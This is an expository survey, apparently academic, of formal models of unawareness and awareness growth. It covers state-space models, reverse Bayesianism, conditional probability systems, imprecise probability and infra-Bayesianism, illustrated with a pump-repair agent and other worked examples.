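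In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016), Fritz and Lederman object that the theorem does not justify the title of the 1998 paper. The proof needs the three conditions to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only because the agent considers them possible. Fritz and Lederman build a three-state model in which necessitation holds throughout, the three conditions hold in the state that represents the real situation, and the agent is unaware of something in that state. The drawback is that the agent must consider possible a state in which it would know exactly what it was unaware of. They reply that such states are only devices for specifying what the agent knows. They add that the repair Dekel and colleagues suggest lets the laws of logic fail in the agent's states.

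They also give a new impossibility result, whose assumptions need to hold only in the real situation. It assumes that an agent aware of "not E" is aware of E, and that an agent aware of "E and F" is aware of both. In a standard model, "the bearing is worn" is the same event as "the bearing is worn, and a tautology holds". An agent aware of this event is therefore aware of the tautology, and so of the tautology's negation, which is a contradiction. A contradiction is the same event as "a contradiction holds, and the voltage dips", so the agent is also aware of the voltage dip and, by the same argument, of every other event.

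Whether awareness of a conjunction requires awareness of its parts depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it, and they argue that this requirement fails for two of the three. The repair agent with an unused manual on voltage dips may have the concepts to conceive of voltage dips without attending to them. A single state space may therefore be adequate for some kinds of unawareness but not others.

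### State spaces of differing richness

Another repair, from *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; journal version 2006), replaces the single state space with a family of spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others. For example, if there are two propositions, *b* for "the bearing is worn" and *v* for "the voltage dips when the lift starts", there are four spaces.

| Vocabulary | States |
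|---|---|
| *b* and *v* | (*b*, *v*), (*b*, ¬*v*), (¬*b*, *v*), (¬*b*, ¬*v*) |
| *b* only | *b*, ¬*b* |
| *v* only | *v*, ¬*v* |
| Neither | One state with an empty description |

Each state in a richer space corresponds to the state in a poorer one that remains after erasing whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express. For example, (¬*b*, *v*) becomes ¬*b*. An event now contains every state, in any space, whose description makes it true. "The voltage dips" contains *v* from the third space and the two states with *v* from the first. Its negation contains the corresponding states with ¬*v*. The states *b* and ¬*b* in the second space belong to neither, because their descriptions do not mention the voltage.

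Suppose the bearing is sound and the voltage dips, so the true state is (¬*b*, *v*). The repair agent thinks in the second space and considers *b* and ¬*b* possible. It knows an event if all the states it considers possible belong to that event, and it is aware of an event if the vocabulary of those states can express it. So the agent does not know whether the bearing is worn, and it knows that it does not know. It also does not know that the voltage dips. But the event "the agent does not know that the voltage dips" contains only states whose vocabulary includes *v*, and the agent considers none of those states possible, so it does not know that it does not know about the dip.

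The proof of the 1998 theorem now fails at the third line. "The agent does not know that it is unaware of the voltage dip" is still true in every state that can express it, but some states cannot. The agent can know the tautologies in its own vocabulary without knowing this one. Schipper explains in *Preference-Based Unawareness* that these models satisfy all three conditions on unawareness, as well as necessitation and monotonicity.

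This picture is closer to orthodox Bayesianism than it may seem. *Probabilistic Unawareness* describes a man named Pierre who has not asked himself whether there is an airport within a kilometre of a house. For him, states that differ only over the airport count as a single state. When he thinks of airports, they become separate again. De Canson's refinement view describes awareness growth in the same way. An orthodox Bayesian can give Pierre probabilities over his present, coarser states. The other state spaces are useful mainly for describing what he is missing, or for comparing him with someone who is missing something else.

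Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, study such comparisons in procurement. In an example based on theirs, one contractor prices items *a* and *b* at 23 and 41, a total of 64. Another prices *b* and *c* at 38 and 29, a total of 67. Neither needs to suspect that its list is incomplete. A mediator combines the lists and asks both contractors to price all three items. The first then adds 16 for *c* and bids 80. The mediator repeats this process until nobody revises a bid. Pram and Schipper show that suitable payments can make honest reporting the best strategy and make the result efficient given everything the participants are collectively aware of, though the result still leaves out any item that none of them has thought of.

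Agents may describe the world in incompatible terms. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) gives an example in which one agent describes the oil price in steps of $10 and another in steps of 100 yuan, worth $15. The second agent's "between 500 and 700 yuan" means $75 to $105, which the first cannot express exactly. The widest range it can express within those limits is $80 to $100, and the narrowest that covers them is $70 to $110. If the first agent gives these two ranges probabilities of 20% and 35%, it can conclude only that the probability of the second agent's statement is between 20% and 35%.

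### Knowing that something is missing

The unaware agents described so far need not suspect that their lists are incomplete. An agent that does suspect this has awareness of unawareness, the closest concept in this literature to noticed confusion. KU introspection allows this suspicion because it only rules out an agent knowing that it is unaware of a specific event.

Halpern and Rêgo express this by adding "for all" and "there is" to the logic of awareness. The formula ∃*x* ¬A *x* means that there is a sentence of which the agent is unaware, and X(∃*x* ¬A *x*) means that the agent explicitly knows this. The agent can be aware of ∃*x* ¬A *x* because it refers to no particular sentence. One of their examples is a family doctor who knows that specialists are aware of things that could improve a patient's treatment.

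A flaw in their first version of the logic, from 2006, was that an agent could not be uncertain whether it was aware of everything. All worlds shared one language, and the agent was aware of the same sentences in every world it considered possible, so it was aware of everything either in all of those worlds or in none of them. In the 2009 version, the language can differ between worlds. Suppose the repair agent is aware only of *b*. It can consider two worlds possible: one whose language contains only *b*, where it is aware of everything, and one whose language also contains *v*, where it is not. Since it cannot tell which world is actual, it can be uncertain whether it is aware of everything.

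Schipper's *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (2022) gets a similar result with layered state spaces. It attaches to each state a "domain of discourse", a set of events that may include some that the state's own vocabulary cannot express. This makes it possible to model a client who consults an expert only when the client knows that the expert might be aware of something the client is not. In another example, one expert is aware of two propositions but does not know whether either is true, while a second expert is aware of only one of them and knows whether it is true. The client can know all this about the experts without being aware of either proposition, and may have reason to hire both.

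A recent theorem seems to rule out such knowledge. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026) assumes monotonicity and that whatever the agent knows is true, but not necessitation. The event ¬K(Ω) is then the agent's failure to know the full state space. By truth, K(¬K(Ω)) lies inside ¬K(Ω). By monotonicity, it also lies inside K(Ω). Since ¬K(Ω) and K(Ω) do not overlap, the agent never knows that ¬K(Ω) holds. Rathke concludes that an agent cannot know whether it knows everything, and that learning does not change this. If the repair agent discovered the voltage dip, it would learn that its old list was incomplete, but not whether the new one is complete.

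The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than this one. By monotonicity, an agent that knows anything also knows Ω, so ¬K(Ω) holds only where the agent knows nothing. But the repair agent knows a lot about pumps and is still unaware of the voltage dip. The models of Halpern and Rêgo and of Schipper can represent this combination.

These models specify what it is to know that one is unaware of something, but not what evidence would justify that belief. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that agents apparently get such evidence by learning to recognize the situations in which their awareness is likely to grow, even though they cannot predict what they will become aware of.

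### Giving the unknown a probability and a utility

*Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) develops a theory of choice based on this suspicion. It adds to the known consequences of an action an abstract consequence *x*, "none of the above". In its example, a patient chooses between an established medication and a new one. Each can lead to success, failure or *x*, an unforeseen side effect. A state specifies what each medication would do, so there are nine states, and only four don't include *x*.

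Karni and Vierø require that any bet the agent considers can be settled afterwards. An act may therefore yield an unknown consequence, *x*, only in states where one turns up. If the agent's preferences among such acts satisfy their axioms, the agent behaves as if it maximized expected utility, with a probability for each state and a utility for *x*. The utility of *x* reflects whether the agent faces the unknown with fear or excitement.

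Suppose success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. The established medication succeeds 70% of the time and never produces *x*. The new one has a 75% chance of success, a 15% chance of failure and a 10% chance of *x*. Its expected utility is 0.75 + 0.1*u*(*x*), which exceeds the established medication's 0.7 only if *u*(*x*) is above −0.5. For a fearful patient with *u*(*x*) = −1, the new medication's expected utility is 0.65, so the patient prefers the old one. If the same patient had left *x* out and rescaled the other chances, the new medication would have had an 83% chance of success and looked clearly better. Karni and Vierø describe a reversal in the other direction, where a patient excited about the unknown prefers the new medication.

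A discovery does not always make *x* less probable. Karni and Vierø point out that exploring the Earth left fewer regions to explore, while discovering atoms gave people reason to think they were more ignorant than they had thought. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to decisions with long time horizons.

### Whether the catch-all has come back

"None of the above" with a probability attached looks much like the catch-all hypothesis. Schipper, in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, says that Karni and Vierø's approach essentially features "catch all" propositions. Karni and Vierø note that the economist Mark Machina had earlier applied "none of the above" to states, whereas they apply it to consequences. This lets an agent treat one action as more likely than another to bring a surprise. But their theory does not answer the old complaint about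 where the probabilities come from. It derives the probability of *x* from the agent's preferences, so it assumes the agent already has definite attitudes to the unknown. It would not help the repair agent work out how probable its readings are if the cause is unlisted. The objection therefore succeeds here, and de Canson could cite the theory as evidence that catch-alls are workable.

Halpern and Rêgo and Schipper have a better reply. "There is something I am unaware of" is a claim about the agent, and it does not imply the claim about the pump that "the cause is something other than these three." An agent may be certain that it has never thought of most facts about electricity and still be right that the bearing is worn. To act on its awareness of unawareness, though, the agent has to judge whether what it is missing matters to the pump. If it expresses that judgment as a probability, it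 again has a catch-all, but now has a reason for including it.

The catch-all is hardest to recover for an agent that is convinced its list is complete, and de Canson admits that her refinement view does not fit this case. In an example from Guerdjikova and colleagues, one agent regards a negative oil price as impossible and a second allows for one, so the second agent's "below 200 yuan" covers a possibility that no statement in the first agent's language covers. They translate the second agent's statement as a special element, \*, which stands for everything the first agent can express and possibly more. The first agent cannot divide \* any further than its own language allows, and \* may have no negation, so the agent cannot assign a probability to "the part of \* that I had ruled out". A repair agent convinced that there are only three possible causes would be in the same position if an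 electrician mentioned the power supply. It could register that the electrician meant something beyond its list, but it would have no proposition of its own to give the missing probability to.

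## How beliefs should change when a new hypothesis appears

An electrician tells the repair agent that the lift makes the building's voltage dip, and that this could stop the pump. The agent now needs a probability for this fourth hypothesis, but conditioning on evidence by Bayes' rule cannot supply one. If the probabilities of the hypotheses already on the agent's list summed to 1 before the evidence, they still sum to 1 afterwards, leaving none for the new one. If the voltage dip was in the hypothesis space with a prior of zero, its posterior is zero whatever the evidence, and if it was not in the space, it has no prior to update.

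Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, observed that conditioning can only shrink the set of possibilities an agent considers, because evidence rules possibilities out and never adds any. Columbus presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but he could not have listed the discovery of a new continent. Karni and Vierø therefore proposed a separate rule for updating beliefs when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities.

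An agent with a catch-all hypothesis reserves some probability for possibilities it hasn't thought of. In an example from *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025), someone drawing balls from an urn gives red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4 and "a new colour" 1/4. When a green ball turns up, they can give green part of the probability reserved for a new colour and leave red and blue unchanged.

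An agent without a catch-all has to take the probability for a new hypothesis from its old ones. Pettigrew (2022) gives a betting argument for this in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* An agent that gives a worn bearing a probability of 0.6 and a blocked filter 0.4 will pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if the bearing is worn, and $40 for one that returns $100 if the filter is blocked. It gets its $100 back if either cause is right. Once it learns that a voltage dip is another possible cause, it can see that the two bets together may lose everything and cannot make a profit, so its old probabilities are too high.

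### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø's rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, is that the ratio between the probabilities of any two old hypotheses should stay the same. If P is the agent's probability function before the discovery and P⁺ the one after it, then

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

for all old hypotheses A and B with positive probability. If the voltage dip gets 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions.

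| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Blocked filter | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Voltage dip | (not considered) | 0.2 |

The bearing is still one and a half times as probable as the filter. The name fits because ordinary conditioning undoes the change. If the agent later rules out the voltage dip, the probabilities of the bearing and the filter return to 0.6 and 0.4.

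Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. As in their medication example, a state specifies what every action would lead to. With two actions (replace the bearing, clean the filter) and two consequences (the pump runs, the pump stops), there are four states. Adding a third consequence, such as "the pump runs until someone uses the lift", makes nine states, and the probabilities of the four old ones keep their ratios to each other. Adding a third action instead, such as fitting a voltage stabilizer, splits each old state in two, which makes eight, and the total probabilities of the four pairs keep the old ratios. The rule also covers states that the agent had conceived of but thought impossible.

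The crucial assumption is that a discovery should not change the agent's preference between two bets that differ only in what they pay under the old possibilities. Suppose the agent gives a worn bearing a probability of 0.6 and a blocked filter 0.4. A bet that pays $40 for a worn bearing and one that pays $60 for a blocked filter are then both worth $24. If the discovery lowers the probabilities to 0.48 and 0.32, both bets are worth $19.20, so the agent is still indifferent. If the agent instead moved to 0.4 for each, with 0.2 for the new hypothesis, it would prefer the filter bet without having learned anything about filters or bearings.

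Karni and Vierø also assume that a discovery leaves the agent's attitude to risk unchanged. Schipper reports that he and Ma tested this assumption in 2017 and could not reject it, though their participants only became aware of extra outcomes in some lotteries.

The rule does not determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not determine its priors either. But old evidence can help set the new hypothesis's probability. The original repair agent gave the bearing 98% and each of the other explanations 1%. If it treats the voltage dip as having had a prior of 5% all along, and the readings have the usual 1 in 100 probability given a dip, the dip's posterior is over 99.9%. The bearing is still 100 times as probable as the filter, but its own probability has fallen to about 0.06%. Keeping the ratios between the old explanations therefore doesn't stop them all from becoming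 improbable when the original list was bad.

### When the new idea bears on the old ones

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new idea favours one old hypothesis over another. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she has to work late, but he sees her enter his best friend's house that evening. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair, not just warm friends. Somebody then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely relative to friendship than it did before.

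Suppose he initially gave an affair a probability of 2% and friendship 98%. He thought such an evening had a probability of 20% if they were having an affair and 0.1% if they were friends. Seeing his partner at the house therefore raises the probability of an affair to 80%. Then he thinks of a party, which would give friends a reason for secrecy, so he raises the 0.1% to 2%. With the same priors and no new observation, the probability of an affair falls to 17%.

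The same can happen when a new idea only divides the old possibilities more finely. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realizes that its dialogue could be easy or difficult. This person thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and so expects easy dialogue. Because they associate easy dialogue with thrillers, a thriller becomes more probable relative to a comedy.

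A defender of the rule could say that the agent's awareness first grows with the ratios intact, and then the agent learns something. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as ad hoc, because the learning in the second step would have no obvious cause. I think the defence is better than they allow for the surprise party, where the learning does have a cause. The man's priors are still in the ratio 2:98, but he has changed his view of how well friendship explains what he saw. However, this defence only works for an agent that has stored its evidence and priors separately, because an agent that stores only its posteriors can't recalculate them.

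New ideas also tend to arrive with information. The electrician may have mentioned the voltage because she saw the lights flicker. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) models agents for whom a disclosure can both introduce an idea and convey information, and it does not require the old probability ratios to stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2019) separates the two effects and shows that the fixed-ratio rule holds for the whole change in belief exactly when becoming aware involves no ordinary conditioning. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) generalizes the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out some old states.

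*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) applies a restricted rule of this kind to procurement. A buyer has not thought of all the costs a contractor might have, and the contractor may point out the missing ones before she makes an offer. The buyer can learn something from the contractor's decision to speak, so she keeps the old probability ratios only among the cost levels she cannot rule out. In the model, if the buyer has overlooked only the lower-cost kinds of contractor, no contractor will mention them, because that would make most contractors look worse.

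### What is left of the rule

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio between the probabilities of two old hypotheses, A and B, should stay fixed when the new idea is evidentially irrelevant to the choice between them. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, examines a formal version of this condition from Steele and Stefánsson's earlier work. In that version, the new idea is irrelevant if A and B are both incompatible with it, or if supposing it true would leave the ratio unchanged. Mahtani tests the condition on two cases with the same logical structure.

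In the first case, a guest in a flat hears singing in the shower. The guest thinks the singer is either the landlord or Bob, the only tenant they know of, and then realizes there might be another tenant. In the second, someone about to toss a fair coin believes that the tails side always shows a lion, and then discovers that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives one natural response to each case, with illustrative numbers.

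| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin toss | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The condition correctly keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the landlord and Bob fixed, because both are incompatible with the other tenant. It also fixes the ratio between heads and the lion, because both are incompatible with Stonehenge. But then giving Stonehenge any positive probability pushes heads below 0.5, although the person knows that the coin is fair.

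Mahtani argues that no formal restriction will get both cases right, since they differ only in what the person already thought about the possibility that had not come to mind. She suggests that agents often have dispositions toward such possibilities, reflected in how surprised they would be to learn that one was true. She allows that in some cases one could say the agent had a probability for the possibility all along. That would bring her close to the orthodox Bayesians.

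For the repair agent, the choice depends on where its 0.6 and 0.4 came from. If its records show that 40% of shutdowns have hydraulic causes, and a blocked filter was the only hydraulic cause it knew, then a new hydraulic cause, such as air in the intake, should take its probability from the filter and leave the bearing at 0.6. If the agent had only judged the bearing to be one and a half times as likely as the filter, the new cause should take probability from both. The rule that holds in both cases is to keep the ratios that are based on knowledge the new hypothesis does not affect. An agent can follow this rule only if it knows what its probabilities are based on.

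In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) divides awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises its space of possibilities, then extends its beliefs to the new space. Roussos argues from Mahtani's cases that a rule for the second stage needs an account of the first.

Pettigrew thinks that a new idea can justify a change in probabilities even if it isn't evidence for or against anything. Someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics gives "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" a probability of 1/3 each. They then learn that there are two kinds of liberal and give each of the four positions 1/4, which makes "liberal" twice as probable as "conservative". Pettigrew claims only that this change is permissible, because the person would have chosen these priors if they had known of four positions from the start. This argument is less persuasive for pumps, because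 learning that a bearing can wear on its inner or its outer ring is no reason to think that a worn bearing is more likely.

Pettigrew also adapts six standard arguments for conditioning on evidence to cases of growing awareness, and they support different rules. Two place no constraint on the new probabilities. Another two require the agent's present probabilities to be a weighted average of those it might move to. This is a weak demand, because an agent at 1/2 may plan to move to 7/12 after one discovery if it plans to move to 5/12 after another. The last two imply that the old probabilities should not change when a discovery only divides old possibilities. But they depend on the agent still having reason to trust its prior, and Pettigrew argues that learning that its list of possibilities was incomplete can remove that reason.

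Schipper models this loss of trust. His agent weights several candidate priors and uses the one with the most weight. Suppose it gives 0.9 to a prior of (1/2, 1/2) over two hypotheses and 0.1 to a prior of (2/3, 1/3). When a new hypothesis arrives, each prior can be extended in many ways that preserve its ratios. If the first prior's weight is spread evenly over ten extensions, each gets 0.09. If the second prior's weight all goes to one extension, that extension now has the most weight, at 0.1. The agent switches to it, and the ratio between the two old hypotheses changes from 1:1 to 2:1. It switches because it uses only the prior with the most weight. An agent that averaged over all its priors would keep its overall probabilities for the two old hypotheses.

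### Evidence that no hypothesis can explain

A fixed-ratio rule doesn't help when the evidence rules out every old hypothesis, because no ratios are left to keep. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the economists Evan Piermont and Marie-Louise Vierø study this situation in *Unintended Consequences*.

The agent assigns probabilities to causal models. A causal model is a set of equations that determine some variables from others, such as "the pump runs if the bearing is sound and the voltage is steady". In each period, the agent acts by setting some variables and then observes others. The same model is true in every period. Randomness comes from background variables, whose values vary from period to period with probabilities the agent knows.

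The models with positive probability are the support of the agent's beliefs. If an observation is impossible under every model in the support, Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø therefore equip the agent with a conditional probability system, an idea from the 1930s that they trace to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti. It contains a probability distribution μ_F for every non-empty set F of models, which describes what the agent would believe on learning that the true model is in F. Two conditions apply, for all F″ ⊆ F′ ⊆ F:

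$$\mu_F(F) = 1 \qquad\qquad \mu_F(F'') = \mu_{F'}(F'')\,\mu_F(F')$$

The first means the agent accepts what it has learned. The second is ordinary conditioning whenever F′ has positive probability. If F′ has probability zero, both sides are zero for any choice of μ_F′, so the agent's beliefs after the surprise do not have to follow from its earlier ones.

For instance, the repair agent might assign a probability of 0.6 to the bearing, 0.4 to the filter, and zero each to a voltage dip and a faulty pressure switch. It replaces the bearing and cleans the filter, but the pump stops again, which we assume is impossible under the bearing or the filter hypothesis. The agent now uses its distribution for the set {voltage dip, faulty switch} as its prior, which might be 0.7 and 0.3. If the way the pump stopped has a probability of 0.5 under the voltage dip and 0.1 under the faulty switch, the agent's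 posterior for the dip is 0.35/0.38, or 92%.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø interpret the 0.7 and 0.3 as the theorist's description of how the agent would react, and the agent need not anticipate that reaction. The system therefore specifies which hypotheses the agent turns to next but does not explain how the agent comes up with them.

The system also takes over only when the evidence has a probability of exactly zero. The original repair agent's readings had a probability of 1 in a million if the bearing was worn, so this agent would have kept conditioning and reached 98% as before. Schipper describes an alternative by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, in which the agent reconsiders its prior if an event had a probability below a small threshold. The repair agent's readings would trigger this, though the threshold would have to be set relative to the probability of a typical result.

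### Wrong models that come to light and wrong models that do not

*Unintended Consequences* illustrates the theory with two stories. In the first, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting people to hunt them. People do, but they also breed cobras for the money, and many of the snakes escape. In the second, a fictional tribe, the Aitions, performs a ritual before every sunrise, believing the sun would not rise without it. The governor and the Aitions both give their own model a probability of 1, and both would switch to the true model if they saw something their own model ruled out.

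| Action | What the wrong model predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Governor offers the bounty | No snakes (utility −1) | Snake population of 2 (utility −5) |
| Governor offers no bounty | Snake population of 1 (utility −2) | The same |
| Aitions perform the ritual | The sun rises (utility 9) | The same |
| Aitions skip the ritual | The sun does not rise (utility 0) | The sun rises |

Under the governor's model, the bounty scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2, so the governor offers the bounty. It is the only action whose result the model predicts wrongly. The governor sees the result, changes models and withdraws the bounty. Under the Aitions' model, the ritual is the best action, and the model predicts its result correctly, so the Aitions never discover that their model is wrong. The governor is no more open-minded than the Aitions. The governor is certain of the original model,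 sees no value in testing it, and discovers the error only because the action that looked best happened to reveal it.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø call the Aitions' condition a steady state, meaning that the agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, and the result gives it no reason to change them. They prove that the agent always reaches a steady state, though possibly one based on a false model, if nothing happens by chance and the true model is in the conditional probability system. This is because there are finitely many models and each change of belief discards at least one.

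When outcomes are partly random, the agent may never settle on one model. In one example, an agent chooses between right and left and considers two models. In the first, right pays off 75% of the time and left 50%. In the second, the figures are reversed. Both actually pay off 50% of the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, it sees a payoff rate of 50%, which fits the second model, so it eventually switches to left. Left also pays off 50% of the time, which fits the first model, so the agent eventually switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Each individual result is possible under both models, so the agent never sees evidence that would make it abandon them.

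### The value of looking for something unforeseeable

The agents so far explore only in order to find out which of their present models is true. An agent that is certain of one model has nothing to find out, and will not pay anything to explore. The "introspectively unaware" agent that Halpern, Piermont and Vierø add to their theory suspects that its models are incomplete, and values an action *a* at

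$$\text{Val}^*(a) = \xi(a)\,v^* + (1-\xi(a))\,V(a)$$

Here ξ(*a*) is the agent's probability that action *a* will produce a result none of its models can explain, and *v*\* is its estimate of the value of such a discovery. *V*(*a*) is the value it expects if no such result occurs, including the value of its later choices. The agent revises ξ after each observation.

If the Aitions value each day at 0.9 times the day before, performing the ritual forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9), or 90. By their own model, skipping it once and then resuming is worth 0 today plus 0.9 × 90, or 81, so ordinary Aitions never skip it. Introspective Aitions might think a surprise has a 10% chance of happening if they skip the ritual and no chance if they perform it, and plan to resume the ritual for good if the first skip brings no surprise. Skipping is then worth 0.1*v*\* + 0.9 × 81, which exceeds 90 only if *v*\*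 is above 171. With a 50% chance of a surprise, *v*\* only has to be above 99.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø point out that unknown outcomes attract such an agent only when the known ones are poor. If the ritual were worth less to the Aitions, they would need less of a reason to skip it. Even an introspective agent can therefore stay in a steady state with a false model, as long as it is doing well there and has no reason to revise its estimate of how likely a surprise is.

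The model takes ξ and *v*\* as given. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, suggest a way to estimate the value of outcomes that one cannot yet describe. The agent should ask how it would value them if it were more aware but otherwise unchanged, and average over the answers it thinks possible. If the Aitions think their better-informed selves would be equally likely to value the discovery at 100 or at 200, *v*\* is 150. That is enough to justify skipping the ritual if the chance of a surprise is 50%, but not if it is 10%. They have little evidence for choosing between those two figures, because they have never skipped the ritual, which is the only action that could surprise them.

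## The view that confusion calls for sets of probabilities

The Aitions cannot tell whether skipping the ritual has a 10% or a 50% chance of surprising them, and the repair agent cannot tell whether its readings have a probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁷ if the cause is not on its list. Defenders of imprecise probability hold that the evidence in such cases does not support a single number, so the agent should keep every probability the evidence allows and base its decisions on the whole set.

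The underlying distinction between risk, where the chances can be measured, and Knightian uncertainty, where they cannot, goes back to a 1921 book by Frank Knight. A fire insurer with long records faces risk, while the founder of a new kind of business faces Knightian uncertainty.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which the distinction seems to matter. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 if it wins.

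| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| 1b | Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| 2a | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 |
| 2b | Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

Most people prefer 1a to 1b and 2b to 2a. No single probability for black fits both choices. Preferring 1a makes sense only if black is less probable than red, but preferring 2b makes sense only if black is more probable than red, because yellow wins under both 2a and 2b.

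A set of probabilities does fit. A credal set, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define it, is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The urn's credal set contains one distribution for each probability of black from 0 to 2/3. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which an agent behaves as if it had a credal set *C* and followed the rule of maxmin expected utility, choosing the act *a* that achieves

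$$\max_a \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(a)]$$

The last column of the table gives the inner minimum for each bet, so this agent chooses 1a and 2b. One of the axioms is that hedging between two equally good bets is never worse than taking either one. For example, someone who is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow should be at least as happy to let a fair coin decide, which makes the chance of winning 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

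The repair agent has a 5% prior for "something else". If it allows every likelihood from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ for this catch-all, its posterior for a worn bearing is anywhere from 5.9% to 96.5%. Suppose a working pump is worth $1,000, a new bearing costs $300, and an inspection that finds and repairs any fault costs $600. Replacing the bearing is then worth between −$241 and $665, and the inspection is worth $400. The maxmin agent orders the inspection, while an agent that had settled on 10⁻⁷ would replace the bearing. But the agent has no better basis for the two limits than it had for a single number. An agent with no idea of the likelihood would have to allow every value from 0 to 1, and its posterior for "something else" could be anywhere from 0 to almost 100%.

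### Hypotheses that leave part of the world blank

An agent can also use sets of probabilities as its hypotheses. This use is more directly relevant to confusion because it changes what the agent has to get right.

Consider a learner that predicts a coin by Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that the tosses are independent, that the coin has a fixed bias, and that every bias was equally probable at the outset. After *n* tosses with *h* heads, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

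$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

If the assumptions hold, this converges to the true bias. In the earlier example, the coin's runs double in length, starting with one head and two tails. The table shows the learner's predictions at the ends of some of these runs.

| Tosses so far | Heads so far | Predicted chance of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 67% | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 35% | 16 heads |
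| 127 | 85 | 67% | 128 tails |
| 255 | 85 | 33% | 256 heads |
| 511 | 341 | 67% | 512 tails |

More data does not help. In the run of 512 tails, the learner favours heads for the first 171 tosses. If it always guesses the side it gives the higher probability, it is wrong at least 341 times in the first 1,023 tosses. Someone who always guessed a repeat of the last toss would be wrong nine times.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for learners whose hypotheses cannot fully describe their environment, and presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can specify one property of the world and leave the rest open. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis contains every distribution in which those bits are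 certain to be 0, whatever the distribution implies about the odd-numbered bits, which may follow a pattern that no computer can calculate.

A similar hypothesis about the coin is that, from the hundredth toss on, at most a tenth of the tosses so far differ from the toss before. This is true of the doubling runs, though it does not specify when any run will end. If an agent knows this hypothesis is true, it can guess that each toss will repeat the last and be sure of being right about 90% of the time.

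A Bayesian could do just as well here with the hypothesis that each toss has a 99% chance of repeating the last. Kosoy's argument for sets concerns the parts of the world that an agent cannot predict at all. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why an agent could not average over the distributions in the set. She replied that the average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits, which the hypothesis was meant to leave open. Those predictions may be badly wrong, because an agent can use only predictions simple enough for it to compute.

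An infra-Bayesian agent still has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses. If hypothesis *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and consists of the set *C*ᵢ, the value of a policy π is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{P \in C_i} \mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]$$

The agent averages across hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and assumes the worst only within each hypothesis's set of distributions. Kosoy and Appel call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case "Murphy". If every set contains a single distribution, Murphy has no choices to make and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

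Averaging across hypotheses also limits the agent's pessimism. Suppose the repair agent assigns 95% probability to a hypothesis in which the pump behaves normally and 5% to one in which anything may happen, including a fire that destroys the building. If the fire is equally bad whatever the agent does, the second hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it does not affect the choice. The same point appears, with a meteor as the example, in the discussion below Kosoy and Appel's introduction. An agent that put both possibilities into one set, without weights, would plan only for the fire.

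### A bet against a predictor

A betting game shows how leaving something open can help an agent. The game has two yes-or-no questions, and the four combinations of answers are equally probable. A predictor knows the answers, can foresee how the agent will bet, and picks one question to ask. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet gains $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

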